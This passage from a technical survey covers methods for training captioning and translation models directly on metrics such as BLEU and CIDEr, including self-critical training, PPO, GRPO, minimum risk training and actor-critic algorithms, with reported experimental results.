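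The experiments used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. The main reward was CIDEr, a captioning metric that compares n-grams with several references and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. All the models started from the same maximum-likelihood training, which gave a CIDEr score of 90.9 with greedy decoding. REINFORCE without a baseline raised it to 101.9, MIXER with its learned baseline to 104.9, and self-critical training to 106.3. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the reward, and the better baselines added at most 4.4 points. With a stronger captioning model and four random starts, self-critical training scored only slightly higher than a learned baseline, 113.8 against 113.2.

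An ensemble of four self-critical models scored 114.7 on the public test server, compared with 104.9 for the previous best entry. Some of that difference came from the captioning model and from combining four copies. Two ensembles of the same design give a fairer comparison. On the researchers' own test images, the one trained with maximum likelihood scored 106.5 and the one with self-critical training scored 115.2.

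MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary here. Every run still started with pretraining, but applying the reward to whole captions immediately afterwards was faster and gave results that were as good or better.

Rennie and colleagues also trained the same model on each of four metrics. Compared with maximum likelihood, the scores changed by the following number of points:

| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
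|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, and METEOR is another overlap metric. Each metric rose most in the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics, but training on METEOR raised only METEOR and lowered the other three below their scores after maximum-likelihood training. An improvement in only the training metric is therefore weak evidence that the captions are better.

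Self-critical training did not help everywhere. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka tried it and saw no significant improvement over REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, went back to estimating the average reward, but without a separate network. The model samples five captions for each image, and the baseline for each caption is the mean score of the other four. Leaving out the caption's own score keeps the baseline independent of that caption. This method lowered the variance of the gradients and raised CIDEr by between 0.8 and 3.0 points on all four captioning models tested. In five repetitions with one of the models, average CIDEr rose from 127.3 to 127.9. A single other caption is a noisy estimate of the average reward, and using only one as the baseline gave a slightly lower CIDEr than using the greedy caption (122.1 against 122.7).

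### What mattered in large translation systems

Most of these results came from small recurrent networks. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the same techniques on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with up to 24 million sentence pairs. Each BLEU score is an average over at least five runs:

| Training | English to German | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
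|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam-search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE on random samples | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Random samples and reward shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| The same with a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Random samples, shaping and a maximum-likelihood term | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Random sampling worked better than beam search for training, even though beam search finds better translations. Wu and colleagues suggest that beam search's outputs are too similar for the model to learn much from them. Beam search also biases the gradient estimate, because REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average only if outputs appear as often as the policy's probabilities dictate, and beam search almost always returns the most probable ones.

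Reward shaping tries to give each word its own credit. A word's reward is the change in BLEU from adding it to the prefix, and its update uses the sum of that reward and all later ones. This sum equals the final score minus the score of the text before the word. Since the earlier text doesn't depend on the word, its score acts as a baseline. Shaping and a learned baseline each made almost no difference.

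Wu and colleagues infer that the gradients were less noisy than they had expected. They suggest that a well-trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few similar outputs, so one sample represents the average fairly well. In captioning, by contrast, baselines added several points. This difference fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models and metrics also differed.

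Adding the maximum-likelihood objective to the reward helped more than either technique. The best mixture weighted maximum likelihood at 0.3 and the expected reward at 0.7. It improved on plain maximum likelihood by only 0.5 to 0.75 BLEU, much less than the three points MIXER had gained with a weaker model. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka also kept a maximum-likelihood term, with a weight of only 0.005, because training on the reward alone tends to be unstable.

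Wu and colleagues then added text that existed in only one language. The trained model used beam search to generate references for four million Chinese sentences. A second model translated seven million English sentences into Chinese, and the original English served as the reference.

The first procedure can teach the model to sample the kind of output that beam search finds, even though it looks circular. Training on the Chinese sentences alone, with these machine-written references, raised BLEU from 24.29 to 25.22, slightly above the 25.04 reached with human references. The model may still repeat its own mistakes, but this risk did not cancel the benefit here.

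The extra text improved the score more through maximum likelihood training than through the reward. Maximum likelihood training on all the data combined raised the score by 1.84 points to 26.13, and training on the reward afterwards raised it by another 0.60 to 26.73.

### PPO: several updates from the same samples

Sampling is slow. In Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's largest experiment, one pass through the data with the full vocabulary took 141 minutes using maximum likelihood and 636 using REINFORCE. REINFORCE also uses each sample for only one update, because the update changes the policy and the sample no longer comes from it. Repeating the update on old samples often changes the policy so much that it gets worse.

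Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI, makes reuse safer by limiting how much each token's probability can usefully change. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the choice turned out than expected. In REINFORCE with a baseline, this is the reward minus the baseline. For each token, PPO maximizes

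min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces r with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and a typical ε is 0.2. Suppose "the" had a probability of 0.40 when the model sampled it. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.48 does not increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.32 does not increase it any further.

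Taking the minimum lets the gradient correct changes in the wrong direction. If the advantage is positive but updates for other tokens have reduced the probability to 0.30, then r is 0.75 and the unclipped term is smaller, so its gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping is not a hard limit, because updates for other tokens can move a probability past the boundary. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an easily computed approximation to a trust region, which is an explicit limit on how far one update can move the policy.

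Before the first update on a batch, r is 1 for every token, so PPO's gradient equals that of REINFORCE with the same advantages. Like REINFORCE, PPO samples outputs, uses a baseline and doesn't differentiate the reward. It differs in how it handles further updates on the same batch. PPO usually gets its baseline from a learned critic, a second network covered in the section on actor-critic training.

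Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without any limit on policy changes, it was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one robot. Penalizing changes to the policy instead of clipping them gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. These policies were tiny networks that controlled joints, so the exact figures are a poor guide to results on text.

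### GRPO: comparing outputs for the same input

For a language model, PPO's critic is typically another network of about the same size, which takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only after the last token while the critic has to make a prediction at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, replaced it with the average score of a group of outputs. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples G outputs for the same input and gives output i the advantage

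Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the output gets this advantage. The update then uses PPO's clipped objective and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which a later section explains. The paper used 64 outputs per question and only one update per batch, so the ratio r was always 1 and clipping had no effect. The reward part of the update therefore amounted to REINFORCE with a new way of computing the advantage.

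With four translations of the sentence about the cat and unsmoothed BLEU as the reward, the advantages would be:

| Output | BLEU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| the cat sat on | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| the cat sat on a mat | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| a feline was sitting on the rug | 0.00 | −1.5 |

The group comparison does not correct any of the metric's faults. It slightly reinforces the fragment, neither reinforces nor discourages the nearly perfect sentence, and strongly discourages the paraphrase.

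Subtracting the group mean is almost the same as Luo's method. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that the result is exactly the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. The group mean includes the output's own score, which appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output, but this only scales the advantage, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

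Dividing by the standard deviation is a more substantial change because it alters the objective. The advantages no longer depend on the scale of the reward differences. If three outputs score 0.54 and a fourth scores 0.55, the advantages are −0.58 for the three and 1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. With a metric as rough as sentence-level BLEU, training may respond strongly to meaningless differences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also notes that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

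Most GRPO training in 2025 and 2026 has used simpler rewards than BLEU, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with it. For such rewards, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO with large groups maximizes 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate, rather than p itself. An increase in the success rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time as for one it solves half the time.

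*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this as a bias towards nearly decided problems, with the strongest signal going to groups that split 7 to 1. The odd one out in such a group does have a large advantage, with a magnitude of 2.65 compared with 1 for each answer in an even split, but the group's average magnitude is only 0.66. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation even after the division, so evenly split groups still have the most influence, other things being equal. Without the division, the update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which widens the gap between even and uneven groups. The extra weight that the division gives to hard problems can be useful. In a simplified simulation with 6,000 problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version without the division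 stalled.

If all the outputs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems with known success rates. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples others. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO with separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability, and without the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

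GRPO also divides each output's total loss by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favours long wrong answers. With the same negative advantage, each token of a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In tests on mathematics, this made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The resulting objective is PPO's with the group mean as the baseline, which reduces to REINFORCE when there is one update per batch. The paper also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

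Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO with metrics that compare text with a reference. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write long answers, sampled in groups of four, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. The model scored 3.59 before training, 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and 3.98 when the reward came from a scorer trained on human ratings of answers alongside their references. Training on ROUGE-L therefore made the answers worse, but less so than maximum-likelihood training on the references, which brought the score down to 2.59.

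## Minimum risk training and other objectives built from the metric

GRPO scores several outputs for the same input and compares each one with the group's average. Translation researchers began training neural models in much the same way in 2015, under the name minimum risk training. The risk is the expected loss, and the loss is the negative of the score, so minimizing the risk maximizes the expected reward J. Other researchers used the metric to choose the training targets, or replaced it with a smooth formula, instead of sampling outputs from the policy.

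### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the method from older translation systems. For each input, the model samples a set of candidates, and the algorithm discards duplicates. Each candidate y then gets the weight

Q(y) = π(y)^α / Σ π(y′)^α

The weights Q(y) are normalized over the set, so they add up to 1. Training maximizes the weighted average of the rewards, Σ Q(y) × R(y). The exponent α sets how closely the weights follow the probabilities. The weights are proportional to the probabilities when α is 1 and almost equal to one another when α is near 0.

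The two outputs from the previous section have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. With α set to 0.5, each probability is replaced by its square root, about 0.84 and 0.55, and dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The weighted average reward is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.44, compared with a true expected reward of 0.38.

Whole sentences need a much smaller exponent α. If a model gives each word of one 20-word translation a probability of 0.8 and each word of another 0.5, the first translation is about 12,000 times as probable as the second. With α at 1, the second would have almost no influence, however well it scored. With α at 0.005, the value that Shen and colleagues chose, the two translations get weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Raising α to 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply on their validation data, and 0.0001 also gave worse results than 0.005.

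The set provides its own baseline. The gradient of the objective is

α × Σ Q(y) × (R(y) − R̄) × ∇log π(y)

where R̄ is the weighted average reward. In the example R̄ is 0.44, so a single update makes the worse output less probable (0.2 − 0.44 = −0.24) and the better one more probable (0.8 − 0.44 = 0.36). Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, also compare this effect to that of a baseline. When the weights are nearly equal, the reward part of the update is GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor.

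The drawback is that the estimates are biased, so their average over many sampled sets does not equal the gradient of J. In the example, the set contains every possible output, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.38 comes entirely from the exponent. Sampling adds other distortions. Probable outputs are already drawn more often, so a large α counts their probability twice, while discarding duplicates removes some of their influence. The weights also depend only on relative probabilities, so the objective would not change if every candidate became a thousand times less probable. Choshen and colleagues proved in 2020 that the renormalized objective can have different optima from J.

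### How much translation improved

Shen and colleagues sampled 100 candidates per sentence and added the reference to the set. Using 200 candidates brought no significant further gain. Training started from a maximum-likelihood model and used smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the reward:

| Translation task | Maximum likelihood | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English (average of five test sets) | 31.75 | 38.14 |
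| English to French | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| English to German | 16.45 | 18.02 |

They suggest that the gain was larger for Chinese because those datasets have four references per sentence and because the two languages are less closely related. Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations without knowing which system had produced each one. One preferred the minimum risk version in 54 cases and the maximum-likelihood version in 22, and the other did so in 53 and 25, so the improvement was not limited to BLEU.

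A gain of six points is unusual, though. *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (Shao, Feng and Chen, 2018) reimplemented minimum risk training for Chinese-to-English translation and raised average BLEU only from 34.61 to 35.30. Its starting model was about 1.8 points stronger on the three test sets that both papers used, but that is not enough to explain the difference.

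Training on a metric did not always give the best result on that metric. Translation edit rate (TER) measures how many edits would turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. Training on BLEU reduced TER from 60.85 to 53.48, slightly more than training on TER itself did (53.83). Shen and colleagues suggest that this happened because training scores single sentences, while evaluation scores the whole test set.

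### Comparing sequence-level losses

Losses other than the average score can also use a set of scored candidates. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) compared several older ones with the average score on German-English translation. In the table, the "best candidate" is the one in the set with the highest BLEU score. A margin is a required lead in the model's own scores, and this lead grows with the difference in BLEU.

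| Objective | What training increases | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Probability of each reference token | 31.78 |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | The same, with a little probability reserved for other tokens | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | Lead of the best candidate over the model's favourite, up to the margin | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | Lead of the best candidate over every other one, up to the margin | 32.59 |
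| Sequence likelihood | The best candidate's share of the set's probability | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | The same, with poor candidates weighing more heavily | 32.71 |
| Minimum risk | Weighted average score of the set | 32.84 |

The last five rows also include the label-smoothed likelihood loss. Their scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so the choice among them matters little. Label smoothing alone improves on plain maximum likelihood by 0.45 points, and minimum risk training adds another 0.61.

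In a smaller test with five candidates per sentence, minimum risk training scored 32.45 BLEU on its own and 32.85 when mixed with the likelihood loss. The best weight for the likelihood loss was 0.3, as in the later experiments of Wu and colleagues. Generating the candidates once, before training, was 26 times faster than generating new ones at every step, but BLEU fell to 32.44 because the model quickly learns to rank a fixed set correctly and then gains little from further training on it.

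Beam search candidates gave better results than random samples at every set size, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for REINFORCE. One likely reason is that minimum risk training explicitly weights each candidate by its probability, so it relies less on random sampling than REINFORCE does.

Edunov and colleagues left the reference out of the candidate set because including it could destabilize training. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly all outputs and a slightly higher one to the reference, which ruined the candidates it generated. The objective permits this because it depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities.

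The gains shrank as the models improved. Minimum risk training added 2.75 points to a small recurrent network, 0.37 to a strong English-French model, and 0.20 to the same model with a better architecture.

### Sampling targets near the reference

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, reversed the order of sampling and scoring. Their method draws a target from the distribution

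q(y) = exp(R(y, z)/τ) / Σ exp(R(y′, z)/τ)

and then trains the model to reproduce that target by maximum likelihood. The temperature τ controls how far the targets stray from the reference z. Suppose that only three outputs exist, "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on a mat" and the paraphrase about the feline, with BLEU scores of 1, 0.54 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the method draws them 65%, 26% and 9% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, it always draws the reference, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

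The distribution q depends on the reference and the metric but not on the model, so the targets can be prepared before training starts, and no noisy reward multiplies the gradient. Norouzi and colleagues trained from random initial parameters, which does not work with REINFORCE.

But reward-augmented training depends on the reference even more than the other methods do. REINFORCE only needs scores for outputs the model has already produced, so it can use user ratings instead of a reference. Reward-augmented training needs high-scoring outputs in advance, and it gets them by making small changes to the reference.

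Even with a reference, it is difficult to draw outputs in proportion to exp(BLEU/τ), because nobody can list all the sentences with a given BLEU score. Norouzi and colleagues instead used edit distance as the reward. They drew a number of edits, then made that many random changes to the reference, so a target might be "the cat sat piano the mat". In a speech recognition test, the share of wrongly recognized speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9%. The best temperature was 0.9, at which almost every 20-token target contained errors. On English-French translation, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91.

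The translation gain is weak evidence of the value of training on BLEU, since BLEU was not the reward. The gain is about as large as the one Edunov and colleagues got from label smoothing, which also shifts some probability away from the reference. Some of the benefit may come from that shift.

### The link to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, q is also the policy that maximizes J plus τ times the policy's entropy, a term that rewards spreading out probability. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning and reward-augmented training differ when the model cannot match q. The former minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π to q, which heavily penalizes putting probability on poor outputs, while the latter minimizes the divergence from q to π, which heavily penalizes missing any output that is likely under q.

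Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, extended this link to individual tokens. They looked for next-token targets that together reproduce q over whole sequences. The value V of adding a token to a prefix turns out to be

V(prefix, token) = increase in score + τ × log Σ exp(V(longer prefix, next token)/τ)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the second term drops out once the output ends. The target probability of a token is proportional to exp(V/τ). Dai and colleagues proved that these are the optimal values in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning when each token's reward is the increase in score it brings. In the example with three outputs, the targets after "the cat sat on" are 0.72 for "the" and 0.28 for "a", whereas maximum-likelihood training would set them to 1 and 0.

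Computing the values exactly would require following every possible continuation, so Dai and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them. This network sees the reference, which makes its task easier than the generator's. With BLEU as the reward, the average scores over nine runs were:

| Training | German to English | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.01 | 29.54 |
| Reward-augmented, whole sequences | 27.74 | 29.84 |
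| Reward-augmented, token targets | 28.16 | 29.93 |

The token targets helped translation more than captioning. Dai and colleagues suspect that good values are harder to learn when each image has several references.

### Soft n-gram counts

Another group of methods makes the metric itself differentiable by using fractional word counts. In Shao and colleagues' method, the model decodes greedily, and each word counts as its probability instead of 1. An n-gram counts as the product of its words' probabilities.

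Suppose the greedy output is "the cat sat on a mat", with a probability of 0.41 for "a" and 0.9 for every other word. The three matching two-word sequences count 0.81 each (0.9 × 0.9), and the two containing "a" count 0.37 each (0.9 × 0.41). The soft precision is 2.43/3.17, or 0.767. Lowering the probability of "a" to 0.40 raises the soft precision to 0.771, which gives the objective a usable slope, while the true precision stays at 3/5 until another word becomes more probable than "a".

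But the formula includes only words in the greedy output, so the gradient lowers the probability of the wrong word "a" without specifically favoring the correct word "the". The other words' probabilities rise roughly in proportion to their current values, so this works best if the correct word is already a close second. The objective also still jumps when the greedy output changes.

In Chinese-to-English translation, training on soft BLEU raised the average BLEU score from 34.61 to 35.25, about as much as minimum risk training did. Using only the soft precision of two-word sequences raised it to 36.11, so the objective that most closely imitated BLEU was not the best one. Much of this gain came from having the model continue from its own words during training. When it continued from reference prefixes instead, the same objective improved BLEU by only about 0.5 points.

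Zhukov and colleagues use a lower bound on expected BLEU that covers all the words the model might choose, not only the greedy ones. On their smaller dataset, training on this bound beat REINFORCE by 0.67 BLEU points with greedy decoding and 0.25 with beam search. When the model is certain of every word, the bound equals the true value for n-grams of one length, but not for full BLEU, because combining the four lengths makes the bound looser.

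*Don't Take It Literally* (2021) compares each n-gram of the reference with every position in the output, so a correct phrase in a different place still counts. Its loss is an upper bound that generalizes maximum likelihood from single tokens to n-grams.

### Relaxed sampling

Some newer metrics are differentiable except for the choice of words. BERTScore compares the output with the reference using embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained language model computes for each word in its context. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) trained translation models on BERTScore by replacing each chosen word with the average of all word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. But the average of the vectors for "the" and "a" is not the vector of any word, so the metric scores inputs unlike the text it was built for.

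The Gumbel-softmax method produces vectors closer to real words. It adds random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each word's log-probability and computes the weights

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Picking the word with the largest noisy value would give an exact sample from the model, but the formula replaces that choice with a smooth one. If "the" has a probability of 0.39 and noise of 0.5, and "a" has 0.41 and 0.1, their relative weights are 0.59 and 0.41 at a temperature of 1, and 0.97 and 0.03 at 0.1. At a low temperature, the result is close to a single word, but the gradient is close to zero for most draws. Raising the temperature makes the gradient better behaved, but it is then the gradient for a blend of words, which the generator never outputs as text.

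The straight-through version applies the metric to real text by using only the word with the largest weight, but it computes the gradient as if it had used the weighted blend of words. The gradient is therefore that of a different function from the one that produced the score.

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues tested plain and Gumbel-softmax averages on four language pairs. Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1 raised BLEU by 0.11 to 0.58 points, while plain averages lowered it on two of the pairs. They trained the models on reference prefixes, so the method did not address exposure bias. On German-English validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second training pass and returned to its starting level by the fourth, and BLEU fell.

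### Use in 2025 and 2026

Minimum risk training is still used, especially in speech recognition, where the loss is the number of wrong words. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes a version that renormalizes probabilities over beam-search candidates, subtracts their average error and adds a likelihood term. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) weights each candidate by the difference between its error rate and the group average, and interprets the method as a form of REINFORCE. For written text, *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) applies minimum risk training to small language models. It is less clear whether anyone still trains with reward-augmented maximum likelihood or soft n-gram counts.

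Later work uses relaxed sampling with objectives other than BLEU. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) uses Gumbel-softmax to train a generator against a network trained to distinguish generated text from real text. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) passes gradients from a reward model back through softened tokens, but it uses them to steer each output during generation and does not update the generator's parameters.

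*The Weight of Silence* (2026) applies the straight-through version to a chess model that takes four hidden steps before it answers. At a temperature of 1, almost every draw picked the model's top token, so training had few alternatives to compare. Restricting the choice to the top 20 tokens and dividing their logits by 4 before adding the noise restored the variation.

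## Actor-critic training

REINFORCE gives every token in an output the same reward, whereas actor-critic training tries to credit each token separately. It adds a second network, the critic, to the text generator, which is called the actor. The critic predicts how much more score to expect if the actor chooses each possible next token. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) brought this method from reinforcement learning to neural translation.

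### The value of a next token

The value Q of a token is the average score the output will get if the actor adds that token to the prefix and then samples the rest as usual. Suppose the actor has written "the cat sat on". It continues with "the" 40% of the time and "a" 60% of the time, and it always gets the last word right. With BLEU as the score, "the" has a value of 1 and "a" a value of 0.54.

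These values lead to another formula for the gradient of the expected reward:

∇J = E[Σₜ Σₐ ∇π(a | prefix) × Q(a; prefix)]

The first sum runs over the positions t in a sampled output, and the second over every token a in the vocabulary. REINFORCE instead uses only the sampled token and the score of that output. In the example, without a baseline, its estimate for the logit of "the" is 0.6 when the model samples "the" and −0.22 when it samples "a". Summing over both words gives 0.11 in either case, which is the probability-weighted average of the two REINFORCE estimates. The only remaining randomness is in which prefixes are sampled.

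Actor-critic estimates are much less noisy than REINFORCE's, but they are biased, because the true values are unknown and training has to use the critic's predictions instead. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.5 for "the" and 0.6 for "a", every update at this position would make "the" less likely, and drawing more samples would not correct the error.

### The critic reads the reference

The critic is an encoder-decoder network like the actor, but its encoder reads the reference instead of the source sentence. Its decoder reads the actor's output token by token and predicts a value for every word in the vocabulary at each step. Access to the reference makes these values much easier to predict, because BLEU depends only on the output and the reference.

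In one of the paper's examples, the reference was "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor wrote "one of them i want to tell you about here". Where the actor chose "tell", the critic gave "talk" its highest value.

Developers discard the critic after training, so the trained translator needs no references. But training needs a reference for every input, both to compute the score and to supply to the critic. The method divides a known score among the tokens of an output, so it does not help with text without references.

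### Token rewards and temporal-difference targets

A single score at the end of each output gives the critic little to learn from. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, rewarding each token by the change it causes in the score. If the prefixes of a three-token output score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, the token rewards are 0.10, 0.20 and −0.05. These add up to the final score of 0.25, so shaping does not change which policy is best. The value of a token is its own reward plus the expected rewards of later tokens, excluding the score of the prefix before it.

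The critic also needs targets to learn from. One option is the Monte Carlo target, which is the sum of the rewards that followed. For the second token, this gives 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. These targets are correct on average, but they are noisy because they depend on everything the actor sampled afterwards, and the noise grows with the length of the output.

A temporal-difference target uses only the token's own reward and fills in the rest with a prediction:

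target = reward of the token + Σ π(next token) × Q(next token)

If the critic predicts that the third token will add 0.01 on average, the target for the second token is 0.21, and the poor third token that was actually sampled does not affect it. Training the critic on its own predictions is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, but any error in the predictions also enters the targets.

### The training procedure

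The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the actor by maximum likelihood until its validation score stops improving.
2. Freeze the actor and train the critic on outputs sampled from it.
3. Make a copy of each network, called the delayed actor and the target critic.
4. Sample an output from the delayed actor and score its prefixes against the reference.
5. Compute temporal-difference targets from the delayed actor's probabilities and the target critic's values.
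6. Update the critic towards these targets, and update the actor with the critic's values for all tokens.
7. Move each copy a small fraction of the way towards the network it follows, and return to step 4.

Both networks need pretraining because each learns from the other. An untrained actor earns almost no reward, so the critic has little to learn from, and an untrained critic steers the actor's updates in random directions. Later in training, the slow-moving copies keep an error in one network from quickly feeding into the other and back.

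### How training failed and what fixed it

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the parts of the algorithm by changing one at a time on German-English translation. The table gives the best validation BLEU in the first ten passes through the data:

| Change | Validation BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.16 |
| No delayed actor | 22.88 |
| No reward shaping | 22.61 |
| No penalty on the spread of the critic's values | 20.55 |
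| Monte Carlo targets | 16.36 |
| No target critic | 8.14 |

Removing the target critic hurt performance the most. Without it, the targets contain the critic's own latest predictions, so an overestimate raises the targets, which raises the predictions further. In the standard setting, the target critic moves a thousandth of the way towards the critic after each update. Moving it a tenth of the way still gave 22.80, so a short lag is enough. The researchers also tried to do without the target critic by letting the gradient flow through the target. This reduced the critic's error, but its values were unreliable for training the actor.

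Rare words caused another failure. The critic has to give values to more than 20,000 words, but each training step corrects only the value of the word that the actor sampled. A word that the actor almost never samples can therefore keep a value that is far too high, and the actor's update includes every word. The remedy was to add a penalty to the critic's loss:

C = Σₐ (Q(a) − average Q)²

The penalty pulls all the values at a position towards their average. The values of words that the actor samples often can still move away from the average, because training towards their targets counteracts the penalty, while the values of rarely sampled words stay close to it. Changing the penalty's weight between 0.001 and 0.000001 made little difference.

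The actor could also become almost deterministic, which stops it from learning. The gradient for a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between the token's value and the average value under the policy. In the example, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.724) = 0.11 for "the". If the probability of "the" falls to 0.001, the gradient falls to about 0.0005, even though the critic still assigns "the" a much higher value than "a".

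Adding the maximum-likelihood objective helps because its gradient for a reference token is 1 minus the token's probability. For "the", which has a probability of 0.001, this gradient is 0.999. Bahdanau and colleagues gave the objective a weight of 0.1, which still makes its gradient about 200 times as large as the critic's. They found that adding the objective helped but did not consider the problem solved.

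### Results on spelling and translation

In a controlled test, the researchers randomly replaced 30% or 50% of the characters in English text and trained models to restore the original. This task provides practically unlimited training data, so overfitting cannot distort the comparison. The table shows the character error rate in percent (lower is better). "REINFORCE with critic" keeps the sampled score as the reward and uses the critic only as the baseline.

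| Text length, corruption | Likelihood | REINFORCE with critic | Actor-critic | REINFORCE with critic, plus likelihood | Actor-critic plus likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters, 30% | 17.81 | 17.82 | 17.24 | 16.97 | 16.65 |
| 30 characters, 30% | 18.40 | 18.16 | 17.31 | 17.47 | 17.10 |
| 10 characters, 50% | 38.12 | 35.84 | 35.89 | 35.00 | 34.60 |
| 30 characters, 50% | 40.87 | 37.60 | 37.00 | 36.60 | 36.36 |

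Actor-critic training reduced errors in all four settings, and the likelihood term reduced them further. Using the critic only as a baseline worked almost as well.

On translation, the baseline version did better. These are the test BLEU scores on IWSLT 2014, a dataset of about 153,000 German-English sentence pairs from talks:

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.33 | 21.46 |
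| REINFORCE with a linear baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |
| REINFORCE with critic | 22.24 | 22.58 |

The critic clearly helped, but it helped slightly more as a baseline than as a replacement for the sampled score. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the small dataset caused this difference. Actor-critic training fitted the training data faster and began to overfit, while the noisier REINFORCE updates guarded against overfitting.

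The results on WMT14, an English-French dataset with over 12 million examples, support this explanation. Actor-critic training with the likelihood term raised greedy BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85, while REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline reached 29.83. With beam search, the actor-critic gain was much smaller, from 30.71 to 31.13, and REINFORCE with the critic scored only 30.37. Minimum risk training had gained more (1.4 points), but it started from a weaker model and used 100 samples per sentence instead of one.

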